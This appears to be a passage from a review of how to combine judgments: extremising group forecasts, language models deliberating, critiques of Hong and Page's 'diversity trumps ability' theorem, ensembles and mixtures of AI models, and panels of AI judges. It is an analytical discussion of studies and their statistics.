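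Moving a forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction. If the event starts with a 10% chance, one piece of the same evidence raises it to 25% and two separate pieces raise it to 50%. The formula would turn an average of 25% back into 10%, the chance before anyone found evidence. The forecast should move away from the shared starting point, which is often not 50%.

The case for extremising the average forecast of a group of AI models is weak when the models work from the same search results and similar training text. The three models in Spiro's study also overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. When one of them gave a forecast of about 50%, the event usually happened less than half the time, so pushing an average of 55% upwards would tend to make it less accurate. The case could be stronger if the models searched separately and found different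 facts.

### Letting models read each other's forecasts

Models can also pool what they know by reading each other's reasoning. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 yes-or-no questions from the tournament that Aitchison and colleagues used. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model. Each member made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and then made a new one. The group's forecast was the median.

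The table gives average logarithmic scores. Lower is better, and always saying 50% would score 0.693.

| Group | Before reading | After reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different models, different background information | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Different models, same background information | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Copies of one model, different background information | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Copies of one model, same background information | 0.525 | 0.545 |

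Mixed groups improved by about 4%, and same-model groups got slightly worse. Only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a standard correction for running four tests. Comparing the two kinds of group directly gives somewhat better evidence that mixing models matters. Based on the published figures, the difference between their changes is about 2.5 standard errors when all members had the same information, but only about one when they had different information.

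Mixed groups were already ahead by 0.042 and 0.024 before deliberation. These leads were at least as large as the groups' later gains from deliberation, so a developer would get much of the benefit by taking the median forecast of three different models and skipping deliberation.

Schneider and Schramm expected deliberation to help most when group members held different facts. To test this, they had Gemini condense Metaculus users' comments into three separate pieces of information per question. But even giving a model all three did not significantly improve its forecasts, so the experiment could not show whether models benefit from exchanging useful private information. If they do, extremising their revised forecasts would be a mistake, because each forecast would already reflect the others' evidence.

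## The claim that diversity trumps ability

When team members take turns improving a single solution, someone whose own solutions are mediocre may be valuable because they can make progress where everyone else is stuck. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, offer a theorem and a computer simulation as evidence that a random team can therefore beat a team of the best performers. Most objections apply only to the theorem or only to the simulation.

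### Solvers who take turns

In the model, a problem is a finite set of solutions, each with a value between 0 and 1. Exactly one solution has the value 1. For example, the solutions might be designs for a petrol engine, and the value of each design its efficiency. A solver is a function φ that takes any starting solution *x* and returns φ(*x*), the solution where the solver gets stuck. A solver's ability is the average value of φ(*x*) over all starting solutions.

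The members of a team take turns improving a solution. Each works until it gets stuck, and the next continues from there. The team therefore stops only when it reaches a solution that none of its members can improve.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- All solvers agree on the value of every solution.
- No solver ever makes a solution worse, and a solver that receives its own result returns it unchanged.
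- Diversity: for every imperfect solution, someone in the pool can improve it.
- Difficulty: no solver reaches the perfect solution from every starting point.
- One solver has greater ability than all the others.
- The pool contains unlimited copies of every solver, so the same solver can join a team many times.

Suppose one team consists of N₁ solvers drawn at random, and another consists of the N₁ most able solvers from a separate, larger draw of *N*. According to the theorem, with probability one there are sizes N₁ and *N* for which the random team performs better.

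The proof has two halves. Let *m* be the probability of drawing the solver who is least likely to be drawn. Since someone can improve any given imperfect solution, the chance that a random team contains nobody who can is at most (1 − m) raised to the power N₁. If there are *K* solutions, the chance that the team can get stuck at any of the K − 1 imperfect ones is at most

(K − 1)(1 − m)^N₁,

which shrinks to zero as the team grows. A large enough random team therefore reaches the perfect solution from every start.

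The second half concerns the team of the best solvers. When *N* is large enough, the draw contains more than N₁ copies of the best solver, so the N₁ best solvers drawn are all copies of it. A copy can't improve on another copy's result, so the team performs exactly as well as one solver working alone, and by assumption no single solver is perfect.

### An example with three solvers

Romaniega illustrates the assumptions with four solutions and three solvers. Each solver's column in the table shows what it turns each starting solution into.

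| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1/4 | b | a | b |
| b | 1/2 | b | c | b |
| c | 3/4 | d | c | c |
| d | 1 | d | d | d |
| Average result | | 3/4 | 11/16 | 11/16 |

Solver 1 is the best, but it gets stuck at *b*. Solver 2 can turn *b* into *c*, and solver 1 can then turn *c* into *d*. Together they reach the perfect solution from every starting point.

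If all three solvers are equally likely to be drawn, a random team of ten contains both solver 1 and solver 2 about 96.5% of the time. If someone instead draws 60 solvers and keeps the ten best, those ten are all copies of solver 1 more than 99% of the time, and their average result is 3/4. The random team nearly always wins because it nearly always includes the best solver and another solver that can help it.

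Drawing more solvers to choose from even makes the "ablest" team worse. A team of two solvers drawn at random has an average result of 0.806. The ablest two of ten draws average only 0.761, because they are usually two copies of solver 1. Romaniega points out that this happens because copies are allowed.

Removing the copies reverses the outcome in this example. With only one of each solver available, the ablest pair is solver 1 and either of the other two, which are tied in ability. If a coin flip breaks the tie, the pair averages 0.875, compared with 0.854 for a pair picked at random from all three. Solver 1 is also the best team of one, and a team of three has to include every solver, so random selection doesn't beat choosing the ablest solvers at any team size.

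Romaniega also uses the example to argue, mistakenly, that a random team can't outperform the best solver unless it includes that solver. Solvers 2 and 3 together turn *a* into *b* and then *c*. Their average result is 13/16, compared with solver 1's 12/16, so the two weakest solvers make a better team than any number of copies of the best one. They also beat the team of solvers 1 and 3, because solver 3 can do nothing that solver 1 can't.

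### The ring of 2,000 points

Hong and Page's simulation, which doesn't use copies, places 2,000 solutions on a ring and gives each a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver searches the ring using an ordered list of three different step sizes. For example, the solver (1, 4, 11) checks the solution one point ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same four points ahead of its current position, then eleven, and repeats the cycle until none of the three steps leads to a higher value. With steps of up to 12 there are 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 possible solvers, and with steps of up to 20 there are 6,840.

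Hong and Page ranked all the solvers by their average result and compared a team of the best with a team drawn at random. The table gives averages over 50 trials. They measured diversity as the share of positions in which two solvers' lists differ, averaged over all pairs in a team.

| Team size | Largest step | Score, best solvers | Score, random solvers | Diversity, best | Diversity, random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
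| 10 | 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 | 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 | 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 | 74% | 94% |

The random team beat the team of top performers in all three set-ups, by one to three points. Its lead was smallest with teams of 20, because a larger team of top performers has to include more kinds of solver.

Individual ability hardly varied in this simulation. In one typical run with steps of up to 12, the best solver scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3. The ten best solvers averaged 87.1 individually and ten random solvers averaged 85.6, so a team of the best had an advantage of only 1.5 points in individual ability to offset the similarity of its members. A pool that included some very bad solvers would be a harder test of the claim.

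### A missing assumption

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson identified an error in the theorem as Hong and Page had stated it. Their formal diversity assumption requires only that, for each imperfect solution, some solver changes it, even if the change is not an improvement. In Thompson's counterexample, two imperfect solutions, *b* and *c*, have the same value. One solver turns *b* into *c* and another turns *c* into *b*, so the assumption holds. But no solver can get from either to the perfect solution, and the full team does no better than its best member. The theorem becomes true if no two solutions have the same value.

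Daniel Kuehn replied in 2017 that this is a technicality. He argued that a shopper who is indifferent between an apple and an orange still makes it to the cashier, and that a rule for breaking ties would repair the theorem. Romaniega objects that such a rule would pick *b* or *c* but would never lead to the perfect solution. Romaniega is right if the rule only settles which of two equal solutions the team keeps. But if the rule ranks *c* above *b* for every solver from the beginning, the counterexample disappears, because the solver who turns *c* into *b* is making things worse, which the model forbids.

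Sources also disagree about whether Page had already fixed the error in his 2007 book. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, say that the book's assumption is sufficient. Romaniega quotes the book's condition, which is that every imperfect solution is not a "local optimum" for some of the solvers, and finds the same gap in it. Hong and Page's original paper uses that term in two ways. The condition closes the gap if a local optimum is a solution from which the solver sees nothing better, as in the paper's description of the model, but not if it is a solution that the solver leaves unchanged, as in the theorem.

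Either way, the theorem is easily repaired by requiring that, for every imperfect solution, someone can find a strictly better one. Romaniega accepts that this makes the theorem true but thinks it also makes the theorem more obviously empty.

Romaniega found a second error, in Hong and Page's claim that there is always a single best solver when no two solutions have the same value. Suppose solutions *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* have values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. One solver turns *c* into *d* and leaves the rest unchanged, and another turns both *a* and *b* into *c*. Both average 0.625, and together they always reach *d*. If they are the two best solvers in the pool, no random team can beat them. An exact tie requires particular values, but in practice ranking solvers by a test can't distinguish those of nearly equal ability. The "best" team would then probably contain several different solvers,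 and the second half of the proof would fail.

### Is the theorem trivial?

Thompson's more serious complaint is that the corrected theorem has almost no content. It assumes that all the solvers together can solve the problem and that none can solve it alone, and concludes that all of them together do better than the best one. To show what the probability theory adds, Thompson imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers. In 10,000 throws, the best solver will almost certainly come up at least fifty times, so the best fifty are all copies of that solver. The fifty picked at random therefore outperform the best fifty of the 10,000.

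Hong and Page introduced their result with the example of an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between the 20 with the highest scores and 20 picked at random. The theorem does not settle that choice, because the 20 highest scorers would be 20 different people, not copies of one person. Page nevertheless presented the idea to managers as a guide to staffing in *Making the Difference* (2007), which used it to explain why corporate spending on diversity makes business sense. According to Romaniega, that article lists four conditions for the theorem and leaves out several others, including the one about copies.

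Every valid theorem follows from its assumptions, so Hong and Page's theorem is not flawed just because it does. Romaniega explains why it is less informative than Condorcet's jury theorem by comparing the two. Anyone who hears Hong and Page's assumptions in plain words can predict their conclusion, whereas few people could guess from Condorcet's assumptions how reliable a majority of 51 mediocre voters would be.

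Hong and Page anticipated part of the complaint about copies. They wrote that the best team consists of identical solvers only because they had simplified the problem to a finite set of solutions, and that in a more general version its members are merely similar. Romaniega replies that this similarity comes from an assumption in the general version that the most able solvers cluster around the best one. The similarity of top performers, which Hong and Page describe as a discovery, follows in the theorem from how they set up the draw. It is a discovery in the simulation, where nothing in the set-up forces the ten best lists of steps to resemble each other.

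The model also assumes that copies are useless, which is an odd assumption about people. Thompson notes that ten copies of one algorithm told to paint a house will paint the same wall ten times, whereas ten people would divide up the walls. Romaniega imagines creating a hundred copies of the mathematician Terence Tao to work on a hard problem, and in the model the extra 99 would contribute nothing.

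### Randomness or coverage

Defenders of Hong and Page generally treat the simulation as the main result. Grim and colleagues repeated it with teams of nine on 1,000 different rings. Random teams averaged 94.82 and teams of the best performers averaged 92.53, and the random team won 97.6% of the time. Thompson also reproduced the result, and the dispute is over how to explain it.

The theorem can't explain the simulation's result, because the simulation violates the diversity assumption. As Thompson points out, every solver gets stuck at the second-highest point on the ring unless the highest point lies within reach ahead of it. On a ring of 2,000 points, with steps of up to 20, the chance of that is about 1%. So about 99% of rings have at least one imperfect solution that no solver in the pool can improve.

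Thompson attributes the result to randomness. Computer scientists have known for decades that algorithms that make random choices often beat those that follow a fixed rule. To test whether diversity was responsible, Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them scored below the median of 200 random teams.

Daniel Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, answered this in his own 2019 paper by measuring diversity differently. Hong and Page's measure treats (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different because the lists disagree in every position, even though both solvers try the same three steps. Ten solvers with the lists (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4) and so on up to (10, 1, 2) get the maximum diversity score with only ten step sizes between them. But where a team gets stuck depends on how many different steps its members can try. A point that is higher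 than 19 alternatives is likely to be higher than one that beats only ten.

The teams that Thompson published fit this explanation well. The ten best solvers in that run used only ten of the 20 possible step sizes, and three of those solvers used the same steps, 6, 10 and 17, in different orders. The sample random team used 19 of the 20. Grim and colleagues then tested the idea by building teams to cover as many step sizes as possible, and these teams did significantly better than random ones. Random selection helped in the original simulation because it happened to produce good coverage, and someone who knows the solvers' methods can do better by choosing for coverage.

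Thompson also objects to the word "diversity". The measure counts how often two lists disagree, so it could as well be called "hostility", and the simulation would then prove that hostility trumps ability. Grim and colleagues reply that one could say the same of almost any computer model in the social sciences. That is a fair defence of modelling, but anyone who applies the result still has to show that real people or programs differ in the way these solvers do. Hong and Page separated differences in how people solve problems from differences in race, gender or age, and warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and communicate less well.

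### Problems on which expertise carries over

The value of each point on the ring is random and unrelated to its neighbours, so the steps that work well on one ring are no better than others on the next. Grim and colleagues suggest calling the best performers the luckiest. The original simulation has no experts in the ordinary sense, whose skill carries over to new problems. Someone who is good at judging the fuel efficiency of this year's cars, for example, should also be good at judging next year's.

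Grim and colleagues therefore made the rings smoother. They assigned random values only to some points and joined these with straight lines, so that nearby solutions had similar values. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the random points. On smooth rings, a solver's score on one ring helped predict its score on another, and the same methods kept performing best. At a smoothing factor of 5, more than 99% of the top performers could take steps of 1, which are good for climbing a slope, and more than 99% could take steps of 12, which can jump across a dip.

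With steps of up to 12, teams of the best performers, whose members were nearly identical, consistently did slightly better than the more varied random teams once the smoothing factor passed 4. At a factor of 6, the teams of best performers averaged 0.760 and the random teams 0.756, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

At a smoothing factor of 8, random teams won again if solvers could take steps of up to 24, because a larger range of methods leaves more gaps in a team of similar experts. As a rough rule, random teams won when the largest step was at least three times the smoothing factor. They also did better when all members searched from the same point at once and the team adopted the best result than when members worked one after another. Hong and Page had reported that the order of work made no apparent difference, but on smoother rings it mattered a great deal. The best performers had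 more of an advantage when teams were smaller, and teams that mixed top performers with random solvers often did better than teams of either kind alone.

These results show that neither slogan holds in general. They don't show which is true of a particular real problem, because nobody knows the smoothing factor of a problem like drug discovery. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

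### A theorem with the opposite conclusion

Romaniega proves an "ability trumps diversity" theorem to show how much depends on the choice of assumptions. The theorem compares an ability team with a diverse team. Members of the ability team share some knowledge and never make a solution worse, and for any imperfect solution outside their common knowledge, exactly one of them can improve it. The diverse team has more ways to improve almost every solution, but one of its members makes one particular solution worse. Under a new rule for disagreements, if one member changes a solution and the next changes it back, the discussion ends and the team has to accept the solution it had before the two changes.

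The ability team then always reaches the perfect solution. The diverse team sometimes gets stuck in a disagreement, so its average result is below 1.

Romaniega calls these assumptions more plausible than Hong and Page's because they allow disagreement and don't require copies. But they build in the conclusion just as much as Hong and Page's do. The ability team is perfect because it satisfies Hong and Page's own diversity assumption, that someone can always make progress. Only the diverse team has a member who makes mistakes, although having varied methods doesn't make people more likely to make them.

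The ability team's advantage also depends on the stopping rule. Without it, the diverse team would eventually reach the perfect solution too, because whenever the faulty member damages the solution, someone else can turn the result directly into the perfect one, and nobody changes a perfect solution. The proof doesn't establish how large the ability team's advantage is, and it could be tiny.

Romaniega uses the theorem only to show, successfully, that small changes to the model can reverse its message, and does not claim that the theorem describes real groups. Romaniega also identifies a real weakness in Hong and Page's model, which is that a member who damages good solutions, or a team that can't tell better solutions from worse ones, could undo the benefits of variety.

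### Landemore's argument for democracy

The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the theorem to argue that democracies make better decisions than governments run by experts. She reasons that if varied ways of thinking matter more than individual ability, and nobody knows what problems a country will face, the easiest way to get that variety is to include everyone. Holman, Berger and colleagues note in *Diversity and Democracy* (2018) that people have typically taken Hong and Page's model to support democracy over rule by experts.

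The most obvious problem is that the model's solvers never make things worse, while some voters and politicians do. Landemore replies that deliberation filters out bad contributions, so one more uninformed participant would at most delay the result. Romaniega objects that this assumes what needs proof. In the model, bad contributions do no harm because Hong and Page excluded them from the start. Team members in the model also always all agree on the solution in the end, whereas Landemore accepts that real deliberation "rarely produces unanimity".

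*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015) adds that the informal versions of the theorem written for democratic theorists are inaccurate, and that this has misled some of Landemore's critics too. The theorem also can't apply to a problem with only two possible solutions, one right and one wrong, because its assumptions then contradict each other. The diversity assumption requires a solver who can turn the wrong solution into the right one, but that solver would reach the right solution from either starting point, which the difficulty assumption forbids. This rules out yes-or-no referendums and all the other two-way votes that Condorcet's theorem covers.

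Landemore's point about uncertainty is stronger than the theorem and doesn't depend on it. If future problems have little in common with past ones, past success doesn't predict who will do well, just as the best solvers on one of Hong and Page's random rings have no advantage on the next. That weakens the case for giving power to people with good records. But it doesn't show that everyone's participation improves decisions, since people whose contributions can't be predicted could also turn out to be harmful.

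### Choosing a team by where it gets stuck

In the newest defence, *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?* (2025), Barrett agrees that the theorem does not literally apply in realistic cases and that diversity "doesn't really trump ability". But Barrett thinks the theorem's mechanism, "baton-passing", in which one person continues from where another got stuck, is common and important. Barrett says it can even work among people who bargain with one another and don't share values, which Hong and Page's model rules out.

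This supports the conclusion that the best team need not consist of the best individuals. It gives no reason to pick members at random or to ignore ability, and it doesn't imply that a varied team will usually win. In Romaniega's example, solvers 2 and 3 have identical individual scores, but adding solver 3 to solver 1 gains nothing, while adding solver 2 makes the team perfect. Choosing between them therefore depends on knowing where the current team gets stuck and who can make progress from there.

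The same test applies to AI agents, with two differences from the mathematical model. Two runs of one language model can get stuck in different places, so a second copy may still help. An agent can also easily replace a good solution with a worse one. A team that writes software can guard against this by keeping a change only if the program still passes its tests and runs faster. A team that answers factual questions usually has no such check.

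## Mixed teams of AI models compared with the best single model

Mixing six different models is worthwhile only if asking each of them once gives better results than asking the best model six times. Many studies make an easier comparison, either with the team's average member or with a single answer from its best member. A majority vote can beat the average member and still lose to the best one, as the vote of 15 models did on Colombian law. When a team of six beats a single answer from its best member, the gain may come only from having more answers.

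Ability also has to be held constant, because teams that look diverse may simply contain weaker models. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, formed every possible team of two, three or four from 30 models, 31,900 teams in all, and scored them on 356 multiple-choice questions. One way to measure a pair's diversity is the share of questions that the two don't both get right. Averaged over the pairs in each team of three, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.991 with the members' average error rate, so it was almost entirely a measure of how bad the models were. For any pair,

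average error = share both get wrong + ½ × share only one gets wrong.

Among pairs of models with the same average accuracy, those that disagree more are both wrong less often. When average accuracy differs between pairs, a high rate of disagreement may just mean that one of the models is poor.

### Six models or six samples

In a mixture of agents, several models answer a request and another model, the aggregator, reads their answers and writes a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Its mixture of open models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's response to GPT-4's. OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni scored 57.5%, but it wasn't in the mixture, so the comparison doesn't show that mixing caused the gain.

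*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used six older open models to compare a mixed team with repeated answers from the best model. The best model scored 53.1% alone, and the others scored between 25.4% and 43.9%. An aggregator scored 59.1% when it combined one answer from each model and 65.7% when it combined six answers from the best model.

They then tried three small models, one strong in general knowledge, one in mathematics and one in code. On each subject's test, six samples from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures they tried. On mathematics and code, a single answer from the specialist also beat every mixture. But choosing the right specialist requires knowing which one suits each question. Without that knowledge, the best choice for repeated sampling is the model with the highest average across the three tests, 59.7%. Two mixtures beat that, with 59.9%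 and 60.0%, but leads that small could easily be due to chance.

Diversity did help when quality stayed the same. Across about 70 mixtures per test, a one-standard-deviation increase in the members' average accuracy went with a gain of 2.6 to 4.7 points, and the same increase in the variety of their answers went with a gain of 1.4 to 2.8. But adding another model usually changes both. In one test, Li and colleagues used two models with almost equal accuracy, 66.2% and 66.4%. Six samples of one scored 69.0%, six of the other 71.3%, and three of each 70.7%. Mixing would suit someone who couldn't tell in advance which model would benefit more from repeated sampling.

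### How often a vote beats the best member

In each of Kim's 4,060 teams of three, some member was right on a question that the best member missed, but the majority vote beat the best member in only 10% of the teams. Part of the reason is that Kim identified the best member from the same questions, so it may just have been lucky on them. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won 19% of the time. However, the vote had the advantage of using three answers, while the best member used only one. The figures also cover every combination of strong and weak models, including many that nobody would choose.

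Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested all 455 teams of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the team's vote scored ten points below its best member on a hard set of questions and two points below on an easier one. Chen then took six models with accuracies between 74% and 87% and compared teams of three different models with three samples of the best one. The mixed teams scored 2.7 points higher on average and were ahead in all 60 splits of the data. Errors correlated at 0.80 between samples of the best model and at 0.42 between different models. On mathematics problems, where different models' errors correlated at 0.59, the mixed teams led by 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

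This conflicts with Li and colleagues' result for two equally accurate models, where repeating the better choice outperformed mixing. However, they tested only one pair on one set of questions, and Chen describes the benefit of mixing as supported in one setting but not established. Both studies suggest the effect is small when the models are about equally good.

Ali's experiments with pairs help to explain why unequal accuracy does so much harm. Let *r* be the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right, and Δ the difference in accuracy. The share that only the stronger model gets right is then exactly *r* + Δ. If pooling the votes rescues a fraction α of the first group and spoils a fraction γ of the second, the gain over the stronger model is approximately

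αr − γ(r + Δ).

This leaves out the rare cases in which pooling changes the result on questions that both models get right or both get wrong. With 60% of the weight on the stronger model, Ali measured α = 0.338 and γ = 0.165 on a set of science questions. The gain is then positive only if the gap in accuracy, Δ, is less than about 1.05*r*, where *r* is the share of questions that only the weaker model gets right. If that share is 8%, a gap of 5 points gives a gain of 0.6 points, and a gap of 10 points gives a loss of 0.3 points.

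Ali tested 45 pairs. At this weighting, 20 pairs improved on their stronger model on the first set of science questions, 11 on a second set and 7 on computer-forensics tasks. This baseline was hard to beat because the stronger model's score already came from a vote among 24 of its own answers, though the pair had 48 answers.

Ali calls the formula a "predictive law". With α and γ fixed at their values from the first set, the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual gains was 0.51 on the second set and 0.84 on the forensics tasks. That makes it useful for ranking pairs, but on the second set its estimates of the size of the gain were less accurate than assuming no gain. Anyone with two answers per question from each model can rank the pairs better by trying the vote on those answers. On the first set, this gave a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.73 for the formula.

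Kim and Chen appear to disagree about which shared errors matter. After Kim controlled for ability, the share of questions that both members of a pair get wrong was the only measure with a stable relationship to the vote's gain, and the share that all members get wrong had a much weaker one. Chen argues that pairwise figures miss the quantity that matters, which is how often all the models fail. But they are describing different ways of combining answers. If a majority of three needs two correct votes,

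majority's error = sum of the three pairs' joint error rates − 2 × share all three get wrong.

A vote among three models can fail whenever any two of them are wrong, but a method that selects one model's answer can still succeed if at least one model is right.

### When someone can recognise the right answer

The best of Chen's 67 models correctly answered 83.6% of 330 competition mathematics problems. At least one model was right on 94.8% of them. This figure, called oracle accuracy, is the ceiling for any method that chooses among the models' answers. All 67 models failed on the other 5.2%, but the one-factor model, using their average latent correlation, predicted only 2.1%. A few of those failures may be mistakes in the answer key, but pairwise correlations still made the ceiling look higher than it was.

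The ceiling also depends on the format of the questions. For each of 79 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly. Lucky guesses had probably hidden those failures, as they may have on the Colombian-law questions.

A team can reach the ceiling, 11 points above the best model, only by knowing which model to believe on each question. On a smaller pool of 15 models, Chen tried four routers, which read a question and choose a model to answer it. The most successful router captured 9% of the available gain, which could be chance, and another chose the same model every time. The wording of a question seems to be little help in predicting which model will be right.

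Checking the answers directly can work much better than voting. When a program can test code or verify each step of a proof, a team can approach its oracle accuracy (the share of problems that at least one member solves), much as in Hong and Page's model. A mediocre model is then worth adding if it solves a few problems the others can't, even though those correct answers would lose a vote.

The check has to be more reliable for larger teams, though. Suppose only one candidate answer is right. The check always approves it, but also approves each wrong answer 10% of the time. If the team picks at random among the approved answers, it is right 90% of the time with three candidates but only 65% of the time with ten.

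Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, describe this as a "selection bottleneck". Let *M* be the average quality of a mixed team's candidate answers and *O* the average quality of the best candidate. A selector of quality *s*, where 0 is a random choice and 1 is a perfect one, delivers *sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*. If the best single model averages μ, the mixed team beats it when

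s > (μ − M) / (O − M).

With μ = 80, M = 74 and O = 90, the selector needs a quality *s* of at least 0.375. This assumes that repeated samples of the best model are so alike that selecting among them gains nothing. If the best of three such samples averaged 86, the same selector would help the single model too, and the mixed team would need *s* to exceed 6/(16 − 6) = 0.6.

Maryanskyy and colleagues tested the idea on 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, fiction and policy analysis. The table shows how often each team's final answer beat a single answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus, counting each tie as half a win.

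| Team | How it reached its answer | Original judges | Two other judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI judges picked the best | 81% | 61% |
| Three copies of Opus | AI judges picked the best | 51% | 50% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Members voted | 50% | 51% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | One model merged the answers | 18% | 31% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | AI judges picked the best | 93% | 73% |

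The original judges had also picked the winning answers, so their scores for those teams are partly circular. The last column avoids this, and the order of the teams barely changes. But the study didn't test GPT-5.4 or Gemini alone. If the judges liked Gemini's answers more than Opus's, both mixed teams would win even if diversity had no effect. That could also explain why replacing GPT-5.4 with the much weaker Haiku improved the team.

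Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that mixtures lost in Li and colleagues' experiments because merging answers wastes the best one. This fits only part of the evidence. Li and colleagues' aggregator also merged answers when it was given six samples from one model, and there it raised the score from 53.1% to 65.7%. That gain shouldn't occur if merging can't favor better answers and the samples don't differ in any way that would make one worth favoring.

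Kim studied where ensemble gains come from, separating the quality of the candidate answers from their diversity. A model answered 200 factual questions alone, then after seeing three candidate answers from weaker models, then after seeing three from stronger ones.

| What the model saw | Weaker candidates | Stronger candidates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No candidates | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One candidate | 45.2% | 55.3% |
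| One candidate repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three different candidates | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With stronger candidates, a diverse group scored 6.7 points higher than one candidate and 3.3 points higher than the same candidate used three times. Replacing the weaker candidates with stronger ones raised the score by 20.5 points. The mixture may have contributed little to the final 62.0%, because one of the stronger models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 61.5% alone in a separate run under somewhat different conditions.

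### One hundred planted errors

The clearest evidence for mixing models comes from a task where people can check each contribution. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had language models and two commercial reviewing tools look for them. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, although Litvak did not try different temperatures.

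The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak deleted the statement that the authors reported all their measures and exclusions. More reviewers of the same kind would probably miss these errors too.

The figure of 93 is an oracle score. Litvak didn't measure false positives, and the systems in the published results made a total of 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many are presumably duplicates, and some may point out real flaws in the original papers. An author who can quickly tell good comments from bad ones could benefit from nearly all 93 catches, but would have to read a very long list. Keeping only the comments that most systems made would shorten the list, but would also discard every error that only one system noticed.

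### Choosing members by their joint errors

When someone can check the answers, the best model to add is the one that succeeds most often where the current team fails. Litvak ranked the reviewing systems this way, adding at each step the one that caught the most errors that the team had missed so far. The commercial tool Refine.ink caught 57 errors, fewer than five other systems did, but it caught more of the errors GPT-5.5 missed than any other system did. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

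For votes, Turkmen and colleagues prove that picking the most accurate models is best if their errors are independent. For correlated models, they start with the most accurate one and repeatedly add the model whose answer provides the most new information about the truth, given the answers of those already chosen. They estimate this from past questions with known answers. The score for a candidate model can be written as

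information about the truth − overlap with the team's answers + overlap with the team's errors,

provided that errors don't depend on which answer is correct. The last term looks strange, but without it the method would penalise good models for agreeing with each other when they are right. A pattern in the errors can also help to reveal the truth, if the rule that combines the votes takes it into account.

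The methods produced different teams from the same 12 models on true-or-false medical questions. The most accurate model was GPT-5-chat, at 83.1%. Picking by accuracy alone added three more OpenAI models before any other company's. The full method added GPT-4.1, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all at least 72.9% accurate. Without the last term, the second and third models chosen were only 66% and 67% accurate.

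GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9%. The five most accurate models together had an error rate of 17.0%, so adding four models chosen by accuracy did not help. The full method, which chose models by their joint errors, had an error rate of 16.3% with five models. This was about 0.6 percentage points lower than GPT-5-chat alone, but required five times as many calls.

*Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports a similar gain for teams of three drawn from 11 small open models. It scores each team mainly on accuracy, with small bonuses when its models make different mistakes and when they spread probability differently over the possible answers. Teams chosen by this score were right 75.5% of the time, averaged over seven sets of questions, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen by accuracy alone and 71.9% for random teams.

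Measuring joint errors requires more data as the team grows. On general-knowledge questions, Turkmen and colleagues' method had its lowest error, 14.1%, with six models. With all 13, the error rose to 17.1%, worse than the best model alone. Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns, and the researchers had only 8,000 past answers from each model to learn what each pattern meant.

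## AI judges and the oversight of AI systems

People cannot read everything that AI systems produce, so developers use AI judges to grade answers, label training examples and decide whether an agent's work is safe to accept. A single judge has biases, such as favouring whichever of two answers it reads first. A panel should cancel these out if its members' biases differ. Verga and colleagues made the early case for panels in 2024, when their group of smaller models outperformed one large judge at a fraction of the cost. Kohli interprets that result as showing that a panel beats the average judge, and asks instead whether it beats its best member.

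### Nine judges compared with independent ones

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number of votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

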